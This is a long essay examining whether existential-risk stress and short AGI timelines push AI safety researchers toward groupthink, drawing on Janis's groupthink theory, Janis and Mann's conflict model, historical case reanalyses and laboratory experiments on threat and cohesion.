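# Existential stakes, short timelines and decision stress among AI safety researchers

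## Groupthink, AI safety and the question that joins them

Groupthink is a failure of group decision-making, named by the American psychologist Irving Janis in 1971, in which members' wish to agree crowds out their examination of the options. AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The question that joins them is whether stress makes AI safety researchers prone to groupthink. Janis came to think that a close-knit group is in danger of groupthink when it faces a grave outside threat and sees little hope of finding a better plan than the one its leaders favour. Many AI safety researchers believe that AI could cause human extinction, that the danger may arrive within years, and that nobody yet knows how to avert it. If Janis was right, and if these beliefs put researchers in the condition he described, they may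 have settled too early on what to do about AI.

### Janis's model

In *Groupthink*, the article that introduced the idea, Janis asked why capable advisers went along with the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in 1961. They were among the most accomplished men in the government, yet none of them questioned the planners' assumptions about the Cuban forces. Janis read hundreds of documents on that decision and on three others that he counted as fiascos: the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the widening of the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam. He also studied two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that the failed groups had fallen into a way of thinking in which the drive for agreement, which he called concurrence-seeking, "tends to override realistic appraisal of alternative courses".

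In one of Janis's examples, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on President Kennedy's staff, argued against the Bay of Pigs invasion in a memorandum but said almost nothing against it in the meetings. At a party, the president's brother took him aside and told him not to push any further because the president had made up his mind. Janis thought that members of such groups mostly come to believe in the favoured plan rather than merely hide their doubts, so Schlesinger's case fits his account poorly. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, cites a later reanalysis that attributed the Bay of Pigs decision to compliance, meaning public agreement without private acceptance. The difference matters in practice because an anonymous survey can reveal doubts that people are hiding, but not doubts they have talked themselves out of.

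*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out Janis's full groupthink model as a causal chain. It begins with cohesion, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. Structural faults come next: the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it lacks a methodical procedure for weighing choices, or its members share one background and ideology. The third element is what Janis called a provocative situational context, or stressful circumstances. These include high external threat with low hope of improving on the leader's solution, and a temporary loss of self-esteem brought on by recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma. Janis did not list this kind of stress as a cause in his first book on the subject, in 1972, but added it later.

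Together these conditions produce concurrence-seeking, which has eight symptoms. Members overrate the group, believing it invulnerable and never questioning its morality. They become closed-minded, explaining away warnings and holding crude stereotypes of opponents. They also maintain conformity by censoring themselves, pressuring dissenters, and wrongly assuming that everyone agrees, while some act as "mindguards" who shield the rest from unwelcome information. The decision suffers as a result. The group considers few alternatives, loses sight of some of its objectives, and never reconsiders the options it rejected or rechecks the one it chose. It also gathers little information, reads it selectively, and makes no contingency plans.

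Janis thought stress makes people agree because agreement is comforting. In his account, people who share responsibility for a vital decision keep up each other's morale, and open disagreement reminds them that they may be about to make a terrible mistake. He and the psychologist Leon Mann later described groupthink as a collective form of defensive avoidance, the tendency of people under stress to stop searching, forget warnings and rationalise.

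Most people now use "groupthink" for any group that agrees too readily, but Janis defined it more strictly. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, quotes him as requiring practically all the symptoms, together with the conditions that precede them and the defects that follow. The theory is well known but not well confirmed. Esser found the research too sparse and too mixed to judge it, while Aldag thinks the evidence now settles the question against Janis.

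### The vocabulary of AI safety

AI safety researchers do technical or policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some work at the companies that build the most capable systems, and others at universities, charities and public bodies. There is no exact count of them. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview, reports about 1,100 full-time posts in 2025 at organisations that present themselves as AI safety organisations. It also cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, of several thousand people, which includes researchers at large AI companies and in academia.

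Much of AI safety researchers' concern is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which is AI able to do most of the work that people do. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend partly on how it is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Hein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit for leaders of the field, uses a more economic definition. It defines AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing the jobs better and more cheaply than human workers. Those roles include manual jobs such as building and cutting hair, and one respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. A person's timeline is their estimate of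 when AGI will arrive, and a short timeline puts it within a few years.

Alignment means getting an AI system's objectives to match human values. If a misaligned system is capable enough, people may no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that alignment, more than intelligence itself, is the central challenge of advanced AI. The paper adds that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption.

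Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. Not everyone considers the two outcomes equally bad. One respondent at the summit put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future a bad one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describe wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is. AI safety researchers are a self-selected group within that range of opinion, since few people build a career on a danger they think negligible.

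### What researchers propose to do

A strategy is a view of what to do about AI risk and where to send people and money. It is broader than a research project, because someone can spend years studying the inner workings of language models without any opinion on whether the field needs more such studies. Five strategies come up most often.

- Safety teams inside AI companies do technical research on the models that their employers are building.
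- Independent researchers at universities, charities and public institutes work on technical problems from outside the companies, among them the risk assessment and the design of trustworthy systems that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as priorities.
- Advocates of regulation want binding law, and Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, counts 112 British lawmakers who have backed the campaign that his organisation, ControlAI, runs for it.
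- Supporters of a pause want governments or companies to halt or slow the development of the most advanced AI.
- Proponents of automated alignment research want to use AI systems themselves to work out how to align their successors.

A person can back several of these at once, though they compete for the same staff and money. Each has critics. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that supporters of a slowdown name almost no mechanism by which going slower would lead to more care. People at the 2026 summit disagreed over whether automated alignment research is a plan or only the hope that a superintelligence will turn out well.

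### The argument in five steps

Critics have already suspected AI safety researchers of thinking alike. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes an academic who compares her colleagues' wariness of the field to the wariness people feel towards a religious recruiter. The paper *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that communities interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the far future and existential risk have merged into one, and that their ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge now reinforce each other.

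These are complaints about cohesion and insulation. The argument from stress comes at the matter from another side, and there is a reason to take it seriously in this field. Janis, as Aldag points out, meant his theory for extremely stressful decisions, in which severe threat and often lack of time rule out careful thought. A group of people trying to prevent human extinction within a decade looks closer to that than do Brexit or "cancel culture", both of which writers have blamed on groupthink. Put in full, the argument runs:

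1. AI safety researchers believe that catastrophe is likely enough, and near enough, to count as a high external threat.
2. This belief causes them decision stress, the strain of having to make a choice with serious possible losses.
3. They have little hope of finding a better strategy than the one their leading figures favour.
4. Groups in this state seek agreement.
5. The agreement comes before they have examined the alternatives.

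The argument needs all five steps to hold, so modest doubts about each, though different in kind, add up. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The median respondent at the summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25 per cent, but that estimate covered the whole period to 2100, and a threat spread over decades may not affect people the way an expected attack does. Even an imminent danger need not produce decision stress. A researcher can be badly frightened of AI and spend the week debugging an experiment, without having to make any important decision.

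The step about hope is the easiest to misread. In Janis's sense, low hope means having little hope of finding a better option, which is different from expecting a bad outcome. A researcher who expects disaster may believe that the field is neglecting a much better strategy, and so have good reason to keep looking and arguing, while one who is optimistic about the future may see no point in looking beyond the present plan. The step also assumes that the leading figures share one favoured strategy, which the dispute over automated alignment research gives some reason to doubt.

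Frightened people may fall out with each other rather than agree, or they may work harder. Before their experiments on groupthink, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) predicted in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* that threat without cohesion would improve a group's decisions by raising its members' motivation.

Finally, early agreement is not always premature. Settling on an answer before considering the available alternatives is premature closure only if considering them would have been worth the time. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for governments, which they call the evidence dilemma. Acting too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Researchers with short timelines face a version of this dilemma when choosing what to work on.

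Even if the argument fails, the field could still have chosen badly. Researchers could have converged too soon for reasons unrelated to stress, such as because funders preferred one line of work or because that work suited researchers' existing skills.

### A committee and a field

A further difficulty underlies all five steps. Janis studied small groups at the top of a government, and he expected to find groupthink elsewhere only "where small, cohesive groups make the decisions". Before he analysed the Nixon White House's cover-up of the Watergate burglary, another psychologist, Bertram Raven, had looked at twelve people and found little warmth among them. According to Esser, Janis replied that the group that really made the decisions had five members and was cohesive. Whether the case fitted the theory therefore depended on who was counted as part of the group.

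A committee has a chair and meets to reach a decision. Its members can tell who stays silent, and a doubter who wants to stay on the committee has a reason to hold back. AI safety has several thousand people, no chair and no votes, and a researcher who dislikes the prevailing strategy can join a rival organisation or found one. One commenter on the summit survey named five groupings whose outlook differs from the one that fits in best at that event, including academic machine learning, the campaigners of Pause AI and the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established non-profit. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented there.

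The field does contain groups small enough for Janis's model, such as the leadership of an AI company, the board of a charity and the handful of people who decide on a large grant. Their choices determine where many others work. Agreement can also spread without a meeting. Another commenter on the survey described an "echo chamber" in which organisers invite people partly because they hold certain ideas, give them memos by the best-known advocates of those ideas, poll them, and then announce that the leaders of the field agree. An organiser replied that the attendees' own votes soon determined which memos got most prominence, and that many people had probably answered before reading any.

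Even if the commenter was right, that process needs only a choice of who is invited and what they read, not stress or fear of disagreeing with the group. So to show groupthink in AI safety as a whole, one would first have to show it in particular small groups, and then show that the rest of the field follows their decisions.

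## What Janis meant by threat and low hope

Janis took several years to work out what kind of stress puts a group at risk of groupthink. His 1972 book named four causes, and stress was not one of them. According to Esser, Janis drew two more from his study of the Watergate cover-up: a shared ideology among the members and high stress from external threats. He added temporarily low self-esteem last, in the 1982 edition of the book, although he had not seen it in the Watergate group.

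Writers usually trace the whole list to that edition, but some of it may be older. Aldag and Fuller adapted their diagram of the model, which includes both the stress and the low self-esteem, from a 1977 book by Janis and Leon Mann.

Watergate is weak evidence that stress causes groupthink, because Janis got the idea from it. He later called the cover-up his best example of groupthink, but it would fit well with a theory partly based on it whether or not the theory was true.

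### The wording and its parts

Aldag and Fuller's diagram gives the condition as "high stress from external threats with low hope of better solution than leader's". It lists temporarily low self-esteem below this as a second source of stress. Martin and Bartscher-Finzer (2004), in *Zusammenhänge und Mechanismen*, a German study of the theory, reproduce a version from Janis's last book on the subject, published in 1989, that explains the low self-esteem. It can come from recent failures that members blame on their own lack of ability, difficulties with the decision that are great enough to damage their confidence, and moral dilemmas in which every workable option seems ethically tainted. The list ends with "etc.", which suggests that Janis meant these as examples.

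Suppose an AI safety team's main technique has just stopped working on newer models, nobody on the team knows how to fix it, and the only employer with enough computing power to help is a company whose products they consider dangerous. The team has all three reasons for low self-esteem. But it might not face an external threat, and it might have plenty of hope of finding a better plan than its leader's.

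Janis did not make clear whether a group needs every item on the list before groupthink becomes likely. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, distinguish a strict reading, in which groupthink occurs only when all the causes are present, from an additive one, in which each further cause makes it worse. They found no published evidence for either, and thought the results better fitted a looser reading, in which the effect depends on the particular mix of causes. Janis is unlikely to have held the strict reading, since his best example lacked one of the causes. It seems fair to treat high stress from an external threat, together with low hope of improving on the leader's plan, as Janis's condition, and lowered self-esteem as something that can aggravate it.

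### Threats to life and threats to self-esteem

Janis may have meant something more personal by "threat" than an external danger, even one as great as human extinction. Turner and colleagues cite the 1982 edition, where he defined threat as the possible lowering of self-esteem and as the fear of failure or defeat. This definition fits his cases, since Kennedy's advisers were in no physical danger from the invasion of Cuba, and Nixon's aides were afraid of exposure and disgrace. Turner and colleagues complained that earlier experiments had missed this, because the students in them read about and discussed a crisis in which they had almost nothing of their own to lose.

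Other writers define threat more broadly. Aldag and Fuller refer to "external threats of losses", without saying what the losses must be. In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making* (1986), an essay on how leaders might behave in a nuclear crisis, the political scientist Alexander George argued that a threat depends on what a person thinks a situation means for the things they value, and is not a property of the situation itself. By George's definition, extinction threatens anyone who cares about the human future, including someone old enough to expect to die before it happens.

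The choice between these definitions affects which AI safety researchers count as under threat. One researcher might put the chance of extinction at 50 per cent but never have committed herself to any strategy, while another puts it at 5 per cent but has spent ten years, and most of his reputation, on one. She is probably under the greater threat on George's definition, but he is on the definition that Turner and colleagues found in Janis. If their reading is right, a researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction is a poor guide to whether they are under threat in Janis's sense. It would be better to ask what they stand to lose if their favoured strategy turns out to be a mistake.

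The personal reading also better explains why threat should lead to bad thinking. Someone who is afraid of having wasted ten years feels better as soon as he believes that the current plan is good, whether it is or not, so he has a motive to avoid examining it. A comforting belief can also dull the fear of being killed by AI, but someone with that fear still has a strong reason to find out whether the plan works, because believing in a bad plan will not save her.

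If "threat" means a threat to self-esteem, the two sources of stress that Janis lists begin to overlap. One could still distinguish them by saying that the external threat is a loss of self-esteem that members fear, and the second source is a loss they have already suffered. Janis may have intended this distinction, but it is not clear from the diagrams.

### Low hope and pessimism

In Janis's sense, a group member has low hope when she thinks the best alternative the group could find by searching is not much more likely to work than the leader's plan. She is pessimistic about the outcome when she thinks both are unlikely to work. Low hope depends on the difference between the two chances, and pessimism depends on their size, so neither implies the other.

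Suppose she gives the leader's plan a 5 per cent chance of success and thinks a few months of searching would turn up a plan with a 30 per cent chance. She expects disaster either way, but she has a great deal of hope in Janis's sense because she thinks the group could make success six times as likely. A colleague who gives the leader's plan an 80 per cent chance, and thinks no rival plan would get above 50, is optimistic about the outcome but has low hope in Janis's sense. Janis would worry about him rather than her if he were also under strain.

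So a survey that asks researchers only how likely they think extinction is cannot detect low hope. It would have to ask which strategy they think is the field's leading one, and how much better they think the field could do. Turner and colleagues widen Janis's phrase to cover a solution favoured by the leader "or influential group members", which helps with groups that have no formal head, but not when the influential members favour different solutions. If two senior people in an organisation back rival plans, a junior colleague may think that nothing beats the first plan and that almost anything beats the second. Janis's wording doesn't determine whether the colleague's hope is then high or low.

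Low hope can also be reasonable. A team that has spent a year comparing strategies and found none better than its director's will have little hope of finding one soon. A team that has never looked can have equally little hope. Janis's condition therefore identifies groups at risk of not examining their options, but some of these groups will have already examined them.

### The conflict model

Janis and Mann gave a fuller account of hope in their 1977 book, *Decision Making*, which is more about individuals than groups. *Vigilance in the Decision-Making Process Regarding Termination of Pregnancy Following Prenatal Diagnosis* (Gendler, Birk and colleagues, 2022) summarises the book's view of people as "reluctant" decision-makers, beset by doubts and worries. The theory applies to important decisions in which people expect to lose something whatever they choose, according to *Employing a mobile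 health decision aid to improve decision-making for patients*, which describes a trial with prostate cancer patients. Janis and Mann called it a conflict model because the person is pulled both towards and away from each option.

They proposed that how people act under this strain depends on their answers to four questions, two about risk, one about hope and one about time.

1. Are the risks serious if I carry on as I am? Someone who answers no will carry on, a pattern that Janis and Mann called unconflicted adherence.
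2. Are the risks serious if I change? Someone who sees danger in carrying on but none in changing will take whichever alternative looks best without examining the others. This is unconflicted change.
3. Is it realistic to hope for a better solution? Someone who sees serious risks both ways and answers no falls into defensive avoidance. They ignore information that they could use and find reasons to dismiss what they cannot ignore.
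4. Is there enough time to search for that solution and think it over? Someone who has hope but no time becomes hypervigilant and grabs at a way out without thinking through the consequences. Someone who has both hope and time can be vigilant, which means searching thoroughly and weighing the results without bias.

Suppose a safety team's method for detecting deception in AI models is beginning to fail, and the head of the team must decide whether to keep it. If she thinks the failures are trivial, she will keep it. If she thinks they are serious and that she would lose nothing by switching to a neighbouring team's method, she will switch without much thought. The decision becomes difficult when keeping the method looks dangerous and dropping it means abandoning three years of work. Then, if she believes that a better method exists and that she has time to find it, she will search carefully.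 If she doubts that one exists, she is likely to explain the failures away. If she believes one exists but has to report to her board tomorrow, she may seize on the first one she hears about.

Gendler and colleagues list Janis and Mann's seven standards for vigilant decision-making, which include considering a wide range of options and planning for what might go wrong. These are nearly the opposites of the defects of groupthink, so the two theories share a standard of good thinking.

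In this model, people have to be worried before they will make the effort to be vigilant, and they also need hope and time. According to the University of Calgary's *Coping Patterns in Decision Making*, a handout for students choosing a career, people in unconflicted adherence feel little stress or anxiety, and they can stick to a disastrous course because of it. So even if the model is right, a finding that AI safety researchers are under strain would not show that they are thinking badly.

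Defensive avoidance takes several forms, and only some of them would lead people to settle on a strategy. *Decision-Making Styles, Prosociality, and Behavioral Difficulties in Adolescent Offenders* describes the questionnaire that psychologists now use to measure these patterns, which has separate scales for procrastination and for "buck-passing", or leaving the decision to someone else. Janis and Mann also described a third form, bolstering, in which people play up the merits of the option they are inclined to take and play down its faults. They thought of groupthink as defensive avoidance by a whole group. But a group that procrastinates leaves the question open, perhaps for far too long, so groupthink can end in premature agreement only if the group bolsters an option, such as its leader's plan, or perhaps passes the buck to the leader.

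Avoidance can also be temporary. George mentions that when President Truman heard of China's intervention in the Korean War, he first blamed his Republican opponents and then settled down to deal with it. George thought that a spell of denial or blame can even help people under severe stress by letting them recover before they face the problem. But a sudden crisis may not allow time to recover.

*Regulating Emotions during Difficult Multiattribute Decision Making* quotes a description by Mann and colleagues of hypervigilance as a "panic-like" state in which the person searches frantically for a way out and wavers between unpleasant alternatives. Unlike someone in defensive avoidance, who takes in too little information, a hypervigilant person may take in a lot and use it badly.

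Janis's condition for groupthink involves threat and hope but not time, whereas in the conflict model a shortage of time leads to hypervigilance. On these models, the belief that AGI is coming very soon should, on its own, lead AI safety researchers to panic rather than to cosy agreement. Short timelines could still lead to groupthink indirectly, by removing hope of a better strategy. A researcher might reason that any new strategy would take five years to develop, that AGI is two years away, and that the existing plan is therefore the best there will ever be.

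### Hopelessness about nuclear war

In *Problems of International Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, Janis (1986) argued that any discussion of nuclear war, a danger on the scale of extinction, has to begin with the problem of hope. He wrote that people who adopt a hopeless outlook will not want to think or talk about the danger, or listen to anyone who does. He added that researchers and teachers who feel this way will not spend their time studying how to resolve conflicts or telling the public what it could do. He connected this to the conflict model, in which lack of hope is one of the main causes of defensive avoidance.

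The behavior Janis describes here differs from groupthink. Kennedy's advisers met repeatedly about Cuba, whereas the hopeless academic in the 1986 article would rather not attend meetings. If Janis was right about such people, we would expect few of them to be working on AI safety, because they would have left. Some may have stayed for the salary or their friends, and others may have lost hope only recently.

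By 1986 "hope" also had more than one meaning. In the groupthink model it means hope of improving on the leader's plan, and in the conflict model it means hope of finding a better way out of a dilemma than the known options. In the passage about nuclear war it seems closer to hope that people can prevent the war. A person can have one of these hopes without the others. For example, a civil servant who is certain that war is coming may still believe that her plan for shelters would save more lives than the minister's.

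The same shift occurs in *Coping with serious threat*, a Yale experiment that applied the conflict model to the arms race. Its summary says the theory concerns hope that a good decision is possible, but the experimenters tried to raise people's hope of averting a nuclear war. They failed, so the experiment tested neither idea. Anyone repeating it with AI safety researchers would first have to decide which kind of hope to change.

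### Four researchers

These definitions apply differently to four hypothetical researchers who all believe that AI could cause human extinction. Each works in a small team under a director who favours a particular plan.

Ada thinks that every plan will fail, including the director's. She has low hope in Janis's literal sense, since she doesn't expect to find a better plan than the director's. But Janis thought that people under stress agree because agreement is reassuring, and agreeing on a plan she considers worthless can't reassure Ada. The conflict model predicts defensive avoidance for her, most likely the kind that Janis described among people who had despaired about nuclear war. She will put decisions off, leave them to others or stop thinking about the subject. She may let the director's plan through without objecting, which is bad for the team, but she would do it out of resignation.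 If she began to talk herself into the plan, she would no longer believe that every plan will fail and would be in much the same position as Ben.

Ben thinks that only the director's plan can work. He has built his career on it, and the team must decide this month whether to spend its next three years on it. Ben meets Janis's condition because he faces a serious loss, has to make a choice, and sees no hope of a better option. He need not be gloomy, and might give the plan a 70 per cent chance of working. Janis's theory predicts that he will explain away evidence against the plan and welcome colleagues who do the same. If the team is also close-knit and cut off from outsiders, most of Janis's other causes are present too. Ben may still be right about the plan, but his confidence and his colleagues' agreement with him are weaker evidence for it than they would otherwise be.

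Cora is confident that a much better plan exists but expects AGI next year. She does not meet Janis's condition, because she has hope. If she feels she has no time to look for the better plan, the model predicts hypervigilance, in which she rushes from one idea to the next or commits to the first that looks promising. Committing this early could also be premature closure, but it would come from haste and could happen even if she were working alone.

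Cora may not be short of time in the relevant sense, though. The deadline that matters is the one for her decision, and within a year she can spend a fortnight comparing plans. People have made graver decisions carefully in less time. Of the 69 people in Gendler and colleagues' study who chose to end a pregnancy after doctors found a heart defect in the fetus, 54 decided within one to two weeks. Yet 62 of the 69 reported going through all seven steps of vigilant decision-making. They rated their own carefulness afterwards, which probably inflates the figure. Even so, it suggests that people can think carefully under a frightening deadline, and that Cora's hypervigilance would come from her belief that she has to choose today.

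Dan is the most frightened of the four. He sleeps badly and thinks about extinction every day, but he spends his working hours maintaining software that the team would need under any strategy, and nobody asks him to choose one. He doesn't meet Janis's condition, and the conflict model makes no prediction about him because it only covers people who have to make a choice. *Anxiety and defective decision making* (Chapman, 2006) puts anxiety at the centre of groupthink, but even there it means the anxiety that comes with a decision. Dan's distress matters for his own sake and may make him worse at his job, but it can't make him settle on a strategy too early while he isn't choosing one. That changes when a colleague asks him to sign an open letter calling for a pause, or when the director asks the whole team to vote.

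## What experiments and case studies found about threat and stress

If Janis was right, Ben's team will probably persuade itself to accept the director's plan, since its members face a serious loss, have to choose soon and see nothing better. This prediction follows from step 4 of the argument, that groups in Janis's condition seek agreement. Researchers have tested that step by rating historical decisions for stress and signs of groupthink, and by threatening groups of students in laboratories. They found little sign that threat makes groups seek agreement, though some experiments suggest that it makes them decide badly.

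### Historical decisions

In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley re-examined Janis's cases. He split the Cuban missile crisis into a hasty decision and a careful one, which gave him eight decisions, and he classed six of them as groupthink. Esser reports that McCauley checked each decision for eight possible causes. The best predictors of groupthink were little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushed a favourite option and members who were alike. Stressful circumstances, including shortage of time, did not predict it. The number of causes present was not a good predictor either. The Pearl Harbor commanders had only three of the eight and still fell into groupthink, while the Marshall Plan's planners had four and did not.

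In *Assessing political group dynamics*, Tetlock, Peterson and three colleagues (1992) studied Janis's seven cases and three more decisions that he had suggested as likely examples of groupthink: Britain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, the American rescue of the *Mayaguez* crew after Cambodia seized their ship, and the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. They used a Q-sort, in which raters sort a fixed set of statements by how well each describes the group. The raters took the point of view of the historians and journalists who had written about each decision. Appeasement matched the pattern of an ideal case of groupthink, but the two rescues did not.

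The team then estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain. According to Esser, they found strong links from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, and from there to the symptoms and to defective decisions. He describes the result for stress in two ways. In his table, he lists "weak links" to concurrence-seeking from cohesion and from the provocative situational context, but he writes in the text that there was no support for either cause. Ten cases are too few to tell a small effect from none, so it seems safest to conclude that stress had no effect large enough to detect. The researchers suggested a simpler model that leaves out both causes.

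Two larger studies had similar results. Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, examined 19 Cold War crises and found that faulty decision-making was associated with leaders who were not impartial and with unmethodical procedures. It was not associated with a recent failure, one of the things Janis thought would lower a group's self-esteem. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and used a survey of 21 foreign policy experts to score the outcome of each. Stress and time constraints made very little difference to how well the groups handled information or to the outcomes, but the structure of the group did affect the outcomes.

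These studies are weaker evidence against Janis than they seem, because most of the decisions were crises. If stress is high in nearly every case, it cannot explain why some groups fell into groupthink and others did not, even if none would have done so without stress. The raters also worked from accounts by people who knew how each decision had turned out. An author who knows that an invasion failed may be more likely to notice a domineering leader.

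Still, the cases suggest that stress alone is not enough to cause groupthink. Esser describes a study of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. The jurors were cohesive, cut off from outsiders, similar to one another, highly stressed and low in self-esteem, yet the researchers found no symptoms of groupthink. Two of the causes Janis proposed were missing, because no leader pushed a favourite verdict and the jury worked through the evidence methodically. The researchers mainly credited the jury's methodical approach. If they are right, a frightened AI safety team with a fixed procedure for comparing plans may be less prone to groupthink than a relaxed team without one.

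### Threatening groups in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike historians, can threaten some groups and leave similar groups alone. According to Turner and Pratkanis, the made-up crises in earlier experiments rarely affected groups' decisions. Turner and colleagues instead threatened the student participants themselves.

Researchers divided 180 undergraduates into groups of three and gave them a problem about a factory where a team assembling car instrument panels had fallen behind. Work kept piling up at the station of an ageing employee called Joe. Each group recommended a solution, which two coders scored from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1, because none were available. Taking Joe off the station, the answer groups tend to move towards, scored 3. Having the workers swap places every hour, so that work didn't pile up, scored 7.

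To create threat, the experimenters set up a video camera for some groups and told them that training classes on campus and in companies would use tapes of groups that worked badly. They used no camera with the other groups and told them the problem was a pilot version. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name, such as Barracuda, matching name tags, and five minutes to list what the members had in common. The rest had no name and spent the five minutes listing their differences.

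The table gives the averages for each kind of group. The coders scored rejected alternatives on the same scale as the chosen solutions, and the last column combines the students' ratings of how apprehensive, tense and stressed they had felt.

| Kind of group | Chosen solution | Rejected alternatives | Reported strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesive and threatened | 2.39 | 2.93 | 2.47 |
| Cohesive, not threatened | 3.40 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
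| Threatened, not cohesive | 3.87 | 2.43 | 1.99 |
| Neither | 2.32 | 2.58 | 2.38 |

Cohesive groups under threat produced poor solutions, as Janis would have expected. But groups that were neither cohesive nor threatened did just as badly, and threat seems to have helped the groups that were not cohesive. Those groups averaged 3.87 with the threat and 2.32 without it, a statistically significant difference. The most important comparison for Janis is between cohesive groups, which averaged 2.39 with the threat and 3.40 without it, but that difference was not statistically significant.

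It is also unclear whether the camera frightened anyone. Students who faced it did not report more strain overall than those who did not, and the threatened groups without cohesion reported the least of all. The two kinds of group that reported the most strain produced the worst solutions. Stress may have worsened their solutions, but the students rated their feelings after the discussion, so a discussion that went badly may have upset them instead.

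The check on cohesion also failed, since students in the named groups did not report feeling closer than the others did. Two better questionnaires did detect a difference when the researchers repeated the procedure with 72 new students. The camera did make students rate their groups as slightly more cohesive, so danger might contribute to groupthink indirectly, by drawing a team together.

Threat did not appear to make groups settle early. Threatened students were less inclined than the others to say they had stopped looking once they had an acceptable solution (3.55 against 4.69 on a seven-point scale). This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but a later experiment found a similar one. Threatened groups also listed about as many alternatives as the others and took about as long.

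The scores for rejected alternatives suggest that the cohesive, threatened groups went wrong when choosing among their ideas. On average, the ideas they turned down were better than the ones they chose. Cohesive groups with no camera chose solutions that scored 3.40 and turned down ones that scored 2.02. The overall pattern in the scores for rejected alternatives was only marginally significant, so it may not hold up. If it does, the threatened groups chose badly from the options they had, which is a different failure from premature closure. An AI safety team with the same problem would need a better way of comparing its ideas rather than more ideas.

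### An excuse for failure

In another experiment, with 123 students, Turner and colleagues made every group cohesive and changed the threat slightly. Students signed a release form for the tape, and the experimenters promised to hide the students' faces. This time the threatened students reported feeling less comfortable and secure than the others. Their solutions scored an average of 2.17, compared with 3.66 for unthreatened groups.

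A third set of groups faced the same threat with synthesiser music playing in the background. The experimenters warned them that the music would probably be very distracting and would harm their performance, and put up a sign saying so in view of the camera. But the music had made no difference to 40 groups in an earlier trial. The groups that heard it averaged 3.68, as good as the groups that faced no threat.

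The researchers attributed the bad decisions to self-handicapping. People who doubt their own ability sometimes arrange an excuse in advance, even one that makes them do worse, so that failure will reflect less on them. On this view, the groups decided badly because they were protecting their image, and a group that already had an excuse didn't need to make one. The students with the music felt as threatened as those without it, so stress alone cannot explain the bad decisions.

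The experiment didn't show how the threatened groups handicapped themselves. They didn't rush; they took about 26 minutes, compared with about 20 for the unthreatened groups. The researchers borrowed the music from an earlier experiment on people working alone. Those people did worse at anagrams after trying a set of impossible ones, unless they could blame the music. If the same thing happened in the groups, the cause wasn't specific to groups, and it would differ from Janis's idea that people agree because agreement is comforting.

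In both experiments, threatened students reported no more agreement with their solution, and no more discomfort about raising objections, than the others. In the first experiment they listed more favourable thoughts about their solution, which could be rationalisation, but they were also slightly less annoyed by dissent. Neither difference appeared in the second experiment. These were the students' own reports, and Turner and colleagues point out that a group can think itself tolerant because it puts up with harmless objections. Counting the objections in the discussions would have been a better test. The experiments provide some evidence that threat harms the decisions of cohesive groups, but almost none that it does so by making them seek agreement.

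Reducing the threat to a group's image might help even if the danger from AI stays the same. Suppose a charity funds a team to find out whether an AI model is concealing its aims. If the charity says at the start that the problem may be impossible and that it will not blame the team for failing, the members have less reason to defend their image. A widespread belief that alignment is extremely hard might protect thinking across the field a little in the same way, because nobody loses much face by failing at something that everyone expects to fail. Turner and colleagues warn that some common remedies for groupthink, such as outside experts and appointed devil's advocates, may make matters worse if the group feels that they threaten its image.

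Some evidence fits Janis's account better. Rempel and Fisher (1997), in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict*, followed 31 groups of male students through a simulated conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups that came to feel much more threatened became worse at solving problems. The simulation is closer to Janis's cases because the groups had opponents, but the causation could run the other way, since a group that is solving its problems badly has good reason to feel more threatened.

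Esser also describes a 1985 experiment in which he and two colleagues found that groups of people with dominant personalities, who presumably mind disagreement less, were less anxious, argued more openly and made better decisions than groups of less dominant people. This is what one would expect if the stress of disagreeing holds people back, but it isn't strong evidence, since dominant people may differ from others in ways unrelated to stress.

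### Stress and the search for options

The best evidence that stress makes people settle too soon comes from studies of individuals. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) notes that psychologists knew much more about stress in individuals than in groups. In a 1987 experiment it cites, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit, under stress they could control, stress they could not control, or no stress. The stressed students were more likely to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. How students went through the options was related to whether they answered correctly.

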